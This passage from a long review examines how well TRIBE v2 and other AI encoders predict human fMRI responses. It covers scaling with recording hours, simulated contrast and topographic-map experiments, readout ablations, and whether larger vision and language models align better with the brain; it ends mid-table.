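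Moussa and Toneva's results suggest that starting from an already trained model matters a great deal. They fitted linear readouts to individual listeners with between 5 and 40 minutes of data. With little data, these readouts did worse than RABBiT's zero-shot prediction, which used no scans of the listener. Adjusting a small part of RABBiT to the same listener improved on the zero-shot prediction with only five minutes of data. The gains were largest in higher-level language areas, where people differ most.

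The speed of this adaptation mainly shows how similar human brains are to each other. A readout trained on a few brains needs little change to work on another because human brains respond to the same film in much the same way. A score after fine-tuning therefore reflects this similarity as well as any similarity between brains and AI models.

### Why more recording hours raise the score

d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained TRIBE v2 on different amounts of the Courtois NeuroMod data. They found that the encoding score rose log-linearly with the number of hours per person, with no sign of a plateau. In other words,

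score = a + b × log(hours)

with constants a and b, so that every doubling of the data adds the same amount. Suppose that going from 10 hours to 20 raises the score by 0.02. Going from 20 to 40 then adds another 0.02, and so does going from 40 to 80. Each extra hour is worth less than the one before.

d'Ascoli and colleagues saw a strong upward trend in TRIBE v1 that had not reached a plateau, while Scotti and Tripathy called the trend "sub-linear and plateauing". A logarithmic curve explains the disagreement, because it never stops rising but looks flatter and flatter on an ordinary scale. The real trend must eventually flatten completely, because no score can exceed the noise ceiling.

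TRIBE v2's encoders are frozen, so training on more scans changes only the readout. The improvement with more scans shows that the embeddings contain predictive information that the readout could not extract with fewer. It is not evidence that AI models are becoming more like brains. To test that, researchers would have to hold the brain data constant and change the AI model. The Decoder compares the trend to the scaling laws of large language models, in which more data reliably lead to better performance, but in that case the extra data improve the AI model itself.

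The trend also makes scores from different studies hard to compare. A low score may mean that an AI model shares little information with the brain, or that the researchers had too few hours of scans to detect what the two share.

More scans do not always help, either. Moussa and Toneva added about 63 hours of podcast recordings from six people to the *Friends* recordings used to train RABBiT, and the average score on four unseen stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. TRIBE v2's curve comes from adding hours of recordings from the same four people, who were mostly watching one series. Pooling recordings from different laboratories, scanners and types of stimulus may bring smaller gains, so the curve is a weak basis for predicting how much TRIBE v2 will improve as more brain scans become available.

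### A response common to many people

These tests are good evidence that the AI models and the brain share information. The embeddings contain enough information about films and stories for a readout fitted to 25 people to predict part of the response in 695 others. The test material was also new, so neither memorised responses nor the quirks of a few brains can explain the result. Because the readout is nonlinear, TRIBE v2's own scores do not establish linear predictability. The fourth-placed Algonauts entry is better evidence for that. None of the tests compared distances between stimuli or steps of processing, so they do not show whether the models and the brain share geometry or computation.

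The information TRIBE v2 finds is mostly about what viewers have in common. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, trained eight prediction models, one with TRIBE v2's design, on some people and tested them on others, mostly with the same films and clips. Predictions were more accurate in brain regions where different people's responses were more alike. In regions where people differed more, adding the person's own recent brain activity tended to improve predictions more. Noise could explain some of this pattern, since a noisy region will look inconsistent across people and be hard to predict. But the pattern fits the idea that a model given only the film predicts the part of the response that the film evokes in nearly everyone.

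The group response is arguably a better target than an individual's scan. Maier and colleagues distinguish between predicting a recording, where any repeatable signal counts, and testing whether a model is brain-like, where only signals common to most people should count. By the second standard, TRIBE v2's correlation of about 0.4 with the group response is its most relevant score.

But a response can be common to many people without being sophisticated. A sudden loud noise or a cut to a bright scene changes the signal in every viewer at the same moment. A scene that makes everyone's heart beat faster may also change it, and under Maier and colleagues' definition, even that change is part of the signal a model could predict.

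## Simulated experiments compared with real brain maps

Films make it hard to tell why a prediction succeeds, because many things in them change together. When a face fills the screen in *Friends*, someone is usually speaking and the camera has often just cut. A model could score well by predicting the response of a face-selective brain area from the speech or the cut alone. In a controlled experiment, researchers show pictures of faces and places in the same way, for the same length of time and without sound, then subtract one response from the other. This cancels out whatever the two conditions have in common, such as the response to a picture suddenly appearing.

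A simulated experiment runs a classic controlled design through TRIBE v2 and compares the predicted brain map with one measured in people. Pinho, Richard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, third release* that controlled designs isolate one mental function at a time, but use unnatural stimuli and comparisons that the researchers chose in advance. The unnatural stimuli make the test harder for TRIBE v2, since its training included no still pictures.

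### How to make a contrast map

d'Ascoli and colleagues took their experiments from Individual Brain Charting, a French project that scans the same few people on a wide range of tasks. The project began in 2014, and many participants have now spent close to 40 hours in the scanner, according to EBRAINS's *Individual Brain Charting*. The 2024 release covers twelve people.

For the visual experiments, the researchers turned each picture into a still video and presented them in random order, each for one second, with a new one every eight seconds. For each category, they took the model's predicted group response five seconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the average response to the other categories.

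Suppose the model predicts 0.30 for faces, 0.10 for places, 0.14 for bodies and 0.06 for written characters at one point on the brain surface. The last three average 0.10, and subtracting that from the value for faces gives a face contrast of 0.20. If seeing any picture added 0.50 to all four values, the contrast would still be 0.20. Repeating the subtraction at all 20,484 points gives the contrast map.

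The researchers averaged each map within the 360 regions of a standard brain atlas, then correlated the predicted values with the measured ones. This correlation compares values across brain regions, whereas the encoding score compares them across time. A high correlation means that the regions with the strongest preference for faces in people also have it in the model.

The measured maps consist of z-scores, which express each difference relative to the noise in the scans. TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no comparable noise. A predicted map can therefore match the pattern of a real one, but the sizes of their values don't have the same meaning.

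### Faces, places, bodies and written characters

The predicted maps highlighted the areas neuroscientists expect: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word form area for written characters. d'Ascoli and colleagues report a significant correlation between predicted and measured maps. They also note that the predicted response peaks five seconds after the picture, as it does in people, but this is weak evidence because they had shifted the recordings by five seconds before training.

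The maps are better evidence. The readout learned from films which brain areas respond when a face or a building is on screen, and this also worked for isolated pictures. The video embeddings must therefore separate faces from places even without speech, movement or plot.

How closely the maps agree is less certain. Neighbouring brain regions tend to respond alike, so 360 regions provide fewer than 360 independent comparisons, and a test that ignores this will produce significant results too often. The researchers do not specify which test they used. They also name nine regions of interest across the visual and language experiments but list only eight atlas labels for them, so it is somewhat unclear which part of the atlas corresponds to each region.

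A contrast between categories is also a coarse test. An encoding model given only four hand-written labels (face, place, body, written character) could produce the same maps after being fitted to brain recordings. The replication therefore shows that the embeddings distinguish these categories, but it shows little about how they represent differences between individual faces.

*Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* reports a finer test. Its researchers, also at Meta, trained linear decoders on TRIBE v2's artificial brain responses to photographs. A decoder predicts a picture's embedding from a brain response, the reverse of what an encoding model does. They then tested the decoders on real scans, checking whether the correct photograph was among the ten best matches. Decoders trained only on artificial responses did no better than chance on one dataset, with 1,000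 test photographs, and slightly better than chance on another, with 112.

Individual differences could explain part of this failure, because the decoders were trained on a group response and then tested on one person's scans. The artificial responses still improved retrieval by up to 68% when mixed with a small amount of real data. But TRIBE v2 evidently matches the brain much less closely for single photographs than for averages over whole categories.

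### Speech, pain and sentences

The language experiments differed more from the originals. D'Ascoli and colleagues translated the French sentences into English and, because TRIBE v2 does not process words shown on a screen, converted them to synthetic speech. The film in one experiment was not available for download, so they replaced it with clips from the Algonauts data.

| Contrast | Original participants | TRIBE v2's input | Main areas in the predicted map |
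|---|---|---|---|
| Speech against other parts of a film | Watched a film | Algonauts clips with and without speech | Auditory association cortex; more weakly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
| Speech against natural sounds | Listened to recordings | Recordings, eight seconds apart | The same |
| Emotional against physical pain | Read French text | Spoken English | Temporo-parietal junction, middle temporal gyrus |
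| Sentences against word lists | Read French words, flashed one at a time | Spoken English | Mostly left hemisphere, with areas linked to meaning |
| Complex against simple sentences | Read French words, flashed one at a time | Spoken English | Mostly left hemisphere, with areas linked to grammar, such as Broca's area |

All five results agree with what is known about these areas. The separation in the last two rows is the most interesting because it requires more than telling speech from noise. Sentences and word lists both consist of words, yet the model predicts a stronger response to sentences in areas associated with meaning.

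Because the experiments were changed from reading to listening, the simulated response to a ten-word sentence begins in the primary auditory cortex, as expected for a listener but not for a silent reader. Both conditions in each contrast were converted in the same way, so subtracting one from the other should remove most of this difference. Translation from French to English is a bigger concern for the contrast between complex and simple sentences, which depends on grammar that translation may not preserve.

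Replacing the film also weakened the first test because the Algonauts episodes and films supplied much of TRIBE v2's training data. D'Ascoli and colleagues do not specify whether they used only held-out segments. If the test included segments the model was trained on, a correct map would be unsurprising.

The pain result is easy to overinterpret. The temporo-parietal junction is involved in thinking about other people's minds, and researchers use stories about pain to locate it. In the standard version listed in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, participants read about a character in emotional or physical pain and rate the suffering from 1 to 4. TRIBE v2 does not rate suffering. To produce the right contrast, it only needs text embeddings that distinguish passages about grief from passages about injuries, and training data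 in which similar passages went with activity in this area.

### Five components that resemble known networks

d'Ascoli and colleagues also examined the trained readout directly. They applied independent component analysis to the weights of its "unseen subject" layer. This method describes a table of numbers as a mixture of a few patterns that are statistically as independent as possible. They set the number of patterns to five.

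The five patterns resembled the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the areas that respond to motion, the visual system and the default mode network (a set of areas most active when people are not busy with an outside task). To check this, the researchers compared the patterns with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines published brain scans by keyword. Each pattern correlated strongly with just one of five keyword maps.

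The paper calls these the "top five" components, but independent component analysis does not rank its results, as the researchers acknowledge in the methods section. A different number of components would have divided the table differently, and the researchers do not report trying other numbers. A close match is also easier to find when five components are compared with five keywords than when they are compared with a large set of maps.

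The analysis concerns the readout, the part of TRIBE v2 that learned from brain scans. Activity in areas of the same network rises and falls together, and a readout has to reproduce this to predict the recordings. In 2006, Jessica Damoiseaux and colleagues found consistent networks in people lying at rest, without a film or story. The components suggest that the readout learned a realistic organisation of the cortex. They are little evidence about V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT or Llama, since a readout fitted to very different embeddings might contain much the same networks.

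### Maps of visual position and sound frequency

Some areas of the cortex respond most strongly to faces or places, but much of the sensory cortex is organised as maps. Neighbouring points on the retina send their signals to neighbouring points in the early visual cortex, an arrangement called retinotopy. Each side of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. Within each side, eccentricity (the distance from the centre of gaze) changes along one direction of the cortex, and polar angle (the direction from that centre) changes along another. The auditory cortex has a comparable map of sound frequency, called tonotopy, in which neighbouring points respond most strongly to similar frequencies.

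To map polar angle, researchers show a checkerboard wedge that rotates around the centre of the screen while the participant looks steadily at the middle. Each point in the visual cortex responds most when the wedge passes its part of the visual field, so the timing of the response shows which part that is. In the scans that Pinho and colleagues describe, a full turn takes 32 seconds. If the wedge starts at the top, it reaches the right-hand side after 8 seconds when it turns clockwise and after 24 when it turns anticlockwise. With a blood-flow delay of 5 seconds, a brain point that responds to that side peaks at 13 and 29 seconds. Subtracting the second time from the first cancels the delay, and adding the 32 seconds of a full turn and halving the result gives (13 − 29 + 32) / 2 = 8 seconds, or a quarter turn clockwise. Researchers map eccentricity in the same way, using expanding and contracting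 rings.

These wedge and ring scans are part of Individual Brain Charting, but d'Ascoli and colleagues report no simulation of them. Strawa (2026) ran the missing tests on the released model in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*. He wrote down his expectations beforehand. Because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the image, he expected no left-right or polar-angle map. He did expect something like an eccentricity map, because a larger ring changes the average of the whole image. He also expected the response to motion to appear in the right place, since motion does not depend on position. He made no prediction for sound frequency.

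The stimuli were rotating wedges, expanding and contracting rings, checkerboards flickering on one side of the screen, moving and static dots, and tones sweeping up and down over five octaves. Strawa analysed the model's predicted responses with the same kinds of methods researchers use on real scans, then compared the results with published human maps. To test whether a match could be due to chance, he rotated each map at random around the brain's surface. Rotation preserves the map's smoothness but breaks its alignment with the anatomy, so the test accounts for neighbouring regions responding alike.

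A failure to find a map could also mean that the analysis is too insensitive. To test this, Strawa built two versions of a simple stand-in for TRIBE v2 whose responses he could set. One contained realistic maps of position and frequency. In the other, visual points responded only to properties of the whole image, and auditory points only to whether there was a sound. The analysis found the maps he had built in and almost never found maps that were not there.

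| Test | TRIBE v2 | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the visual field (effect size) | 0.05 | 2.73 | 0.01 |
| Match with human polar-angle map (correlation) | −0.02 | 0.997 | −0.01 |
| Points whose preferred position is on the correct side | 61% | 100% | 52–57% |
| Match with human eccentricity map (correlation) | −0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01–0.12 |
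| Frequency gradient in primary auditory cortex (correlation) | −0.07 | −0.99 | 0.12 |
| Spread of preferred frequencies (octaves) | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Stronger response to moving than static dots in motion area (effect size) | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

TRIBE v2 has no detectable left-right or polar-angle map. The result held when Strawa changed the width of the wedge, the size of the stimuli and the treatment of the soundtrack.

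TRIBE v2 has no map of sound frequency either, though its auditory cortex as a whole responds strongly to the tones. Nearly every point there prefers about 1,200 hertz. The preferred frequencies of the middle half of the points span only 0.14 octaves, a difference of about 10%, compared with a factor of four in the stand-in with a map. Adjusting the tones to sound equally loud to a person did not reveal a gradient.

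The motion test gave a very different result. Of the 1% of points that most preferred moving dots to static ones, 22% lay in MT+, the human motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. That is about 45 of 205 points, and MT+ has about 86 points in total. The other 160 lay elsewhere, so the predicted response is centred on the right area but not confined to it. When Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos, the share fell to 10.7%, which is still about 25 times what chance would produce. Removing silence should not affect a motion test, but the readout treats silent audio and missing audio as different inputs.

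The released model gives the wrong map for flickering checkerboards and pure tones, which are among the most basic stimuli in sensory neuroscience, although Meta promises predictions for "almost any sight or sound".

### The eccentricity result and the causes of the missing maps

Whether TRIBE v2 reproduces the human map of eccentricity remains unresolved. With the standard rings, its map had no significant relation to the human one. When Strawa changed the rings, the correlation became positive and significant each time: 0.44 when the screen represented a smaller part of the visual field, 0.76 when it represented a larger part, and 0.47 when he kept the ring's area constant as it moved outwards. The constant-area result shows that the amount of screen lit can't be the whole explanation. Some other property of the image, such as the ring's width or its closeness to the edge of the frame,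 may be responsible. A real map of eccentricity should not appear and disappear with such changes, but a weak one could still exist.

Another result fits poorly with a complete loss of position. A rotating wedge points in each direction once per turn but has the same orientation twice, since a wedge pointing up and one pointing down are both vertical. A response to orientation alone should therefore rise and fall twice per turn. In TRIBE v2's early visual areas, about 74% of the relevant signal did so only once, compared with 60% in the stand-in with maps. Either some coarse information about position gets through in a form that the map tests miss, or the predictions follow the wedge's rotation for another reason.

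The visual map is most likely missing because TRIBE v2 averages over the image, though Strawa inferred this from the design and did not modify the model to test it. V-JEPA 2 could in principle have a feature for "movement on the left" that survives the average, but if it does, the readout makes no visible use of it. The encoder's embeddings of individual patches may well contain a good map of the image, which TRIBE v2 discards before the readout begins. The missing map therefore reflects TRIBE v2's design and may imply nothing about the video encoder.

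Keeping the patches separate might not be enough to restore the map. Participants in the real mapping experiments practised holding their gaze on a central point, with feedback from an eye tracker. People watching a film move their eyes freely, so the same spot on the screen falls on different parts of the retina from moment to moment. A readout trained on such recordings would also need data on where people were looking.

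The missing frequency map has no comparable explanation, because TRIBE v2 does not average its sound features over frequency. The cause may be the training recordings, which contained mostly speech and film sound. Alternatively, the speech encoder may not represent pure tones usefully, or the readout may lose the information. Strawa's tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Low resolution may also contribute. The primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points on TRIBE v2's brain surface, and the model predicts an average over people whose maps need not line up exactly. The stand-in shows that 45 points are enough to detect a clean gradient, but it does not show that they are enough to detect one blurred by averaging.

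### A replication with charts

Both sets of simulated experiments used stimuli that neuroscientists designed to produce strong, well-known effects. Charts are a less familiar case. In 2018, Eric Walden and colleagues scanned 20 people as they answered questions about data shown as bubble charts or as three-dimensional surfaces that look like terrain. For *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, with 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, and ran them through TRIBE v2 as silent, motionless three-second videos.

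For each pair, they subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, then averaged the differences. Because the model's output has no noise comparable to that of human scans, they compared only the sign of the average difference, which shows which kind of chart produced the stronger response. The sign matched the human result in 7 of 9 cortical areas for the colour charts and 4 of 5 for the greyscale ones, or 11 of 14 in total.

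If the 14 signs were independent coin tosses, 11 or more would match about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, because several areas appear in both experiments and a single visual difference between the charts could determine the sign in many areas at once.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While conclude that the agreement lies mainly in visual areas. The signs of the effects hardly support this, since they matched in 7 of 8 visual areas and in 4 of 5 frontal and cingulate areas. The difference is in the size of the effects. The largest, 0.142, was in the visual cortex, while those in frontal and cingulate areas ranged from 0.011 to 0.021. For comparison, most of the model's responses to an ordinary video clip lay between −0.35 and 0.54. One of the small effects is still intriguing. In the left middle frontal gyrus, people responded more to bubbles in the colour experiment and more to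 surfaces in the greyscale one, and the model's prediction also reversed, from −0.011 to 0.012.

One would expect weak frontal effects from TRIBE v2 because it was given no task. Walden's participants had to extract or combine information from the charts, whereas the model received the pictures without the questions. The model takes language only as speech and transcript, so there is no obvious way to supply a written question.

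The missing task does not easily explain the mismatch in the left superior parietal lobule. In the colour experiment, people's responses in this area were stronger for bubble charts, but TRIBE v2 predicted the opposite for both sets of charts. The area helps to process spatial relations, so the error is consistent with the loss of position that Strawa found, although a single area is weak evidence.

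### Similar preferences, different computations

Across these experiments, TRIBE v2 reproduces how the brain responds to the kind of thing shown much better than how it responds to the thing's position. Moving a face from the left of the screen to the right shifts the brain's response to the opposite side of the early visual cortex, but should hardly change TRIBE v2's prediction. The predicted geometry of the early visual cortex therefore doesn't match the brain's, even though the model's face, place and motion areas have the right preferences.

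Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, examined those preferences by generating images rather than choosing them in advance. They adjusted a still greyscale image over 3,000 small steps to raise the predicted response in one area relative to the rest of the cortex. They did this five times for each of seven areas.

The images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, filled with small slanted edges, while those for V4, a later area, filled with curves two to three times as large. This matches what neuroscientists know about the two areas. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the motion area contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the images were still. In people, still pictures that imply motion also activate this area.

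In V1, TRIBE v2 matches the brain's preference for edges without matching the computation behind it. A neuron in V1 responds to an edge at one place in the visual field, and the area as a whole represents which edges are where. TRIBE v2's version of V1 also responds more strongly to small edges, but Strawa found no usable information in it about their position. An experiment contrasting edges with plain surfaces would give the correct result in both the brain and the model despite this difference.

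The place area is similar. Its images were parallel straight lines. Bladon and Bent did not think they looked like places and decline to interpret them further. Rooms and buildings contain many straight lines, so a readout that relied on lines would produce the correct contrast between places and faces without representing places as such.

For the face area, the best greyscale image raised the predicted response to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face reached 0.039. Each value comes from a single picture, and other photographs might score higher. A colour version of the image reached 0.343, partly through a fine texture that does not resemble any part of a face, so the prediction depends partly on features that a person would not recognise as a face.

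These images could help show whether two systems that both favour faces over houses also detect faces in the same way, because systems that detect them differently may respond differently to the images. Bladon and Bent suggest comparing the images with real brain recordings but have not done so. If people's face areas responded no more strongly to these images than to an ordinary portrait, the model and the brain would share a preference for faces but detect them by different features.

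## How much of the prediction comes from the AI models

Researchers can test how much of TRIBE v2's success comes from the AI models and how much from the readout by simplifying the readout while keeping the embeddings, or by replacing the AI models while keeping the readout. d'Ascoli and colleagues simplified the readout. They also removed one or two of the three AI models at a time, but did not replace any.

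### The same embeddings with a linear readout

The paper's linear baseline receives embeddings from the same three encoders but replaces the transformer with one layer that computes weighted sums over nine measurements, one per second. The baseline still has three trained stages, but the whole readout is linear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The researchers let it train for up to 30 passes over the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly.

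TRIBE v2 scored significantly higher than this baseline on every dataset, so part of its success comes from the trained transformer. d'Ascoli and colleagues credit the "advantage of deep nonlinear methods", but the transformer also receives 100 seconds of film at once, while the baseline receives only nine. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the longer window. The paper does not include a transformer restricted to nine seconds, which would separate the two effects.

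The gap between the baseline's score and TRIBE v2's also doesn't show what share of the prediction comes from the AI models. The transformer can only use information that the embeddings contain, and the linear readout learned its weights from brain scans too. If the baseline scored 0.20 and TRIBE v2 scored 0.25, for example, that wouldn't mean the embeddings supply 80% of the prediction and the transformer 20%.

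### Text, sound and video on their own

The researchers also retrained TRIBE v2 on the Courtois NeuroMod recordings with only some of its inputs. With a single input, the average score was lowest for text, higher for sound and highest for video. Sound gave the best predictions near the auditory cortex, video in the occipital and parietal lobes, and text in the language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex.

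An average over the whole cortex favours video, because much of the cortex responds to pictures and the text input is empty whenever nobody is speaking. This ranking therefore does not mean that V-JEPA 2 is more brain-like than Llama. A fair comparison would give two video models the same film, or two language models the same transcript.

Combining the inputs raised the score by up to 50% over the best single input where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and by less in the prefrontal cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the model captures interactions between the senses, but a gain this large could also arise if the effects of each sense simply add together. Suppose a brain area's response is the sum of two unrelated signals of equal strength, one following the picture and the other the sound. A perfect prediction of one signal correlates with the response at 1/√2,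 or about 0.71. Predicting both gives a correlation of 1, which is 41% higher. With three such signals, the gain would be 73%.

If picture and sound interact in the brain, the response to a voice should depend on what is on the screen, such as whether the speaker is in view. A linear readout can add the contributions of picture and sound but cannot represent this dependence. Researchers could therefore look for interactions by checking whether combining the inputs improves the transformer's predictions more than the linear baseline's.

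### Two statements about linearity

In their introduction, d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the success of linear prediction to the alignment between AI models and the brain, but in the appendix they call a linear relation between the two "a phenomenon known not to be true".

Both statements can be correct if the first means that linear prediction works fairly well and the second means that it is not exact. For example, y = x² is not a linear relation, but for values of x spread evenly between 0 and 10, x and y correlate at 0.97, so a straight line predicts y well.

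The statements still support different conclusions. If the success of linear readouts shows that AI models and brains represent things similarly, then anything that only a nonlinear readout can extract suggests a difference in how they represent it. By that standard, TRIBE v2's lead over its linear baseline measures how far linear prediction from the embeddings falls short.

The source cited in the appendix does not show how large the nonlinear part is. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, which d'Ascoli and colleagues cite under another title, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used linear readouts to predict the activity of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. The best networks explained about half of the variance. The team did not test whether a nonlinear readout would explain more, because they were asking whether better AI models predict the brain better.

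### Encoders that nobody swapped

Every result in TRIBE v2 comes from the same three encoders (V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama), and the paper reports no tests with larger, smaller, alternative or untrained ones. The scores therefore do not show how much of the prediction depends on what the encoders learned in training, or whether better encoders would raise the scores.

The encoders are also small compared with the frontier models of late 2026. Even in 2024, the largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as TRIBE v2's text encoder, which is the largest of the three.

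*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues that AI models are increasingly aligning with brains because both must extract the structure in images, text and sounds. If so, more capable models should be more brain-like. Several teams have tested this by varying the AI model, mostly with linear readouts.

### Vision models: small gains, and a reversal

The most controlled test comes from *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, a paper by a Meta team that includes two of TRIBE v2's authors. The team trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, with different sizes, training lengths and types of image. They then used these versions to predict fMRI responses from eight people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs.

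Training length had the largest effect. The average score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Early visual areas approached their final scores first, and prefrontal areas took much longer.

Size made less difference:

| Weights in the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
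| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A roughly 50-fold increase in size raised the score by 11%, mainly in higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex. This comparison leaves out the team's largest model, which has seven billion weights. In the analysis of training length, that model finished with a score of 0.09, lower than the smallest model in the size comparison, though the two averages may not cover the same parts of the brain. The published figures do not show that the gain continues beyond 1.1 billion weights.

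To test whether the type of image matters, the team trained three copies of the 300-million-weight model on ten million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became better at predicting the brain with training, but the copy trained on photographs scored highest, even in V1. The team suggests that this is because people's brains also develop while seeing everyday scenes. A model's similarity to the brain therefore depends partly on whether its training images resemble what people see.

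Linsley and colleagues found that progress in AI can also make the match worse. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with how well a linear readout predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. They used the same neural recordings as Yamins and colleagues did in 2014. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted the neurons better, as in the 2014 study. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

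A second set of monkey recordings gave a similar result for several hundred networks from a public library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network in the most accurate group, predicted the neurons' activity only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues favour the explanation that the newer networks recognise objects by different features from those people use. They asked people to mark the parts of an image that matter for recognising the object, then compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The most accurate networks agreed less with people and relied more on features such as background texture. When the team trained networks to use the same parts of the image as people, the networks also predicted neurons' responses better. This supports the explanation because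 the training changed the features directly.

The networks differed in many ways at once, so the reversal does not show that size itself lowers neural scores. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, architecture nor the variety of training data explained the differences in those scores.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with human fMRI responses to natural images. Models that generalised better also matched the brain better and were more similar to one another.

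The choice of layer can hide such a trend. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) examined the reverse task, identifying images from brain signals. Larger vision models consistently gave better results when the researchers used intermediate layers, but not when they used the final layer, which is the usual choice. Layer choice can't explain the reversal in monkeys, because Linsley and colleagues used the best-fitting layer of each network. The kind of recording might explain it, since a mismatch in what individual neurons prefer could show up in electrode recordings but average out across the many neurons in a voxel.

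Linear prediction may also have become too easy a test to rank the best vision models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the V-JEPA 2 family, which includes TRIBE v2's video encoder, scored highest across the human visual cortex in both linear prediction and a comparison of representational geometry. But in almost every visual region, the best models' linear predictions matched a person's brain at least as well as other people's brains did, so a more brain-like model would have little room to score higher on this test.

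### Language and speech models: an early plateau

During training, language models stop getting better at predicting brain activity long before they stop getting better at language. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the team tested 34 versions of it, saved during training, on five sets of brain recordings. Brain-prediction scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off or declined. The timing was similar in small and large models.

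The plateau may come even earlier. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes work by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were already close to the maximum.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests offer a clue to what the readout uses. The models' command of grammar levelled off at around 4 billion training tokens, close to the peak in brain scores. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving without a matching gain in brain scores. The researchers conclude that the brain's language network mainly represents linguistic form. Their main tests covered only that network, so abilities that models learn later could still help to predict activity in other parts of the brain.

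Human reading times showed a similar split. Early in training, the words that the models predicted poorly tended to be the ones people read slowly. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word. Caucheteux and King had seen a related pattern in fMRI, where the models that best predicted the next word were not the ones that best predicted brain activity.

Larger models also have longer embeddings, which can raise the score simply by giving the readout more numbers to use. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed this advantage by taking 128 numbers from every model, chosen for responding more strongly to sentences than to a control condition. A model's size then no longer reliably predicted its brain score.

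Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested how well models with up to 14 billion weights predicted brain scans of nine people listening to stories. The models included the Llama-3.2 family, which supplies TRIBE v2's text encoder. Models with 3 billion weights did about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, and the 1.5-billion model scored 0.073 lower.

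*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also found a plateau. In three model families, going from about 7 billion weights to 13 or 14 billion did not systematically improve predictions of brain activity. The study used scans from Le Petit Prince, one of TRIBE v2's test datasets.

These results suggest that a somewhat larger language model would add little to TRIBE v2, but the test conditions leave some doubt. Oota and colleagues gave their models at most 20 words of preceding context, compared with 1,024 in TRIBE v2, and larger models may make better use of long passages. The researchers also fitted the readout on only 3,737 scans per person, which may be too few to benefit from a longer embedding. Earlier studies they cite, including one by Richard Antonello and colleagues, found that prediction improved with model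 size.

Brain scores can also stay high when a model's language ability declines. When Oota and colleagues set half of the weights in Qwen2.5-3B's linear layers to zero, its brain score relative to an estimated ceiling fell only from 0.924 to 0.907. Storing the weights less precisely often hurt performance on tests of grammar and discourse but usually had little effect on brain scores.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned to predict the brain poorly with models fine-tuned to keep predicting it well. The two versions of BERT, an older language model, differed significantly in how well they predicted the brain's language areas, but not in how well they modelled language. Skill with language therefore does not guarantee that a model predicts the brain well.

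Fine-tuning the speech encoder on brain recordings improved predictions far more than making it larger. Moussa and Toneva replaced RABBiT's speech model, which has 90 million weights, with one that has 317 million and found almost no difference. When they kept the original speech model frozen, as TRIBE v2's encoders are, the zero-shot score dropped to about 60% of its usual value. Ordinary training on speech evidently leaves out much of the information that predicts the brain's response, or makes it hard to extract.

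### Where the gain stops

Even a score that rises with model size may not reflect a better match in content. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models with brain scans of six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. It divided the episodes into short windows and, for each window, found the five most similar windows, first by the AI model's embeddings and then by the brain scans. The more the two lists overlap, the more similar the local geometry of the embeddings is to that of the brain scans.

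Some overlap arises because films, embeddings and brain signals all change gradually, which makes neighbouring moments look alike in each. To measure this, Waehner and colleagues shifted one series in time so that embeddings and scans came from different scenes. Overlap was clearly higher without the shift, so the models and the brain did share some structure specific to the content. But within each model family, overlap with and without the shift rose and fell almost together as model size changed, so larger models mostly added smoothness over time.

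| Study | AI models | Brain data | Effect of larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* | Vision, 21 million to 1.1 billion weights | Human fMRI | Small gain throughout |
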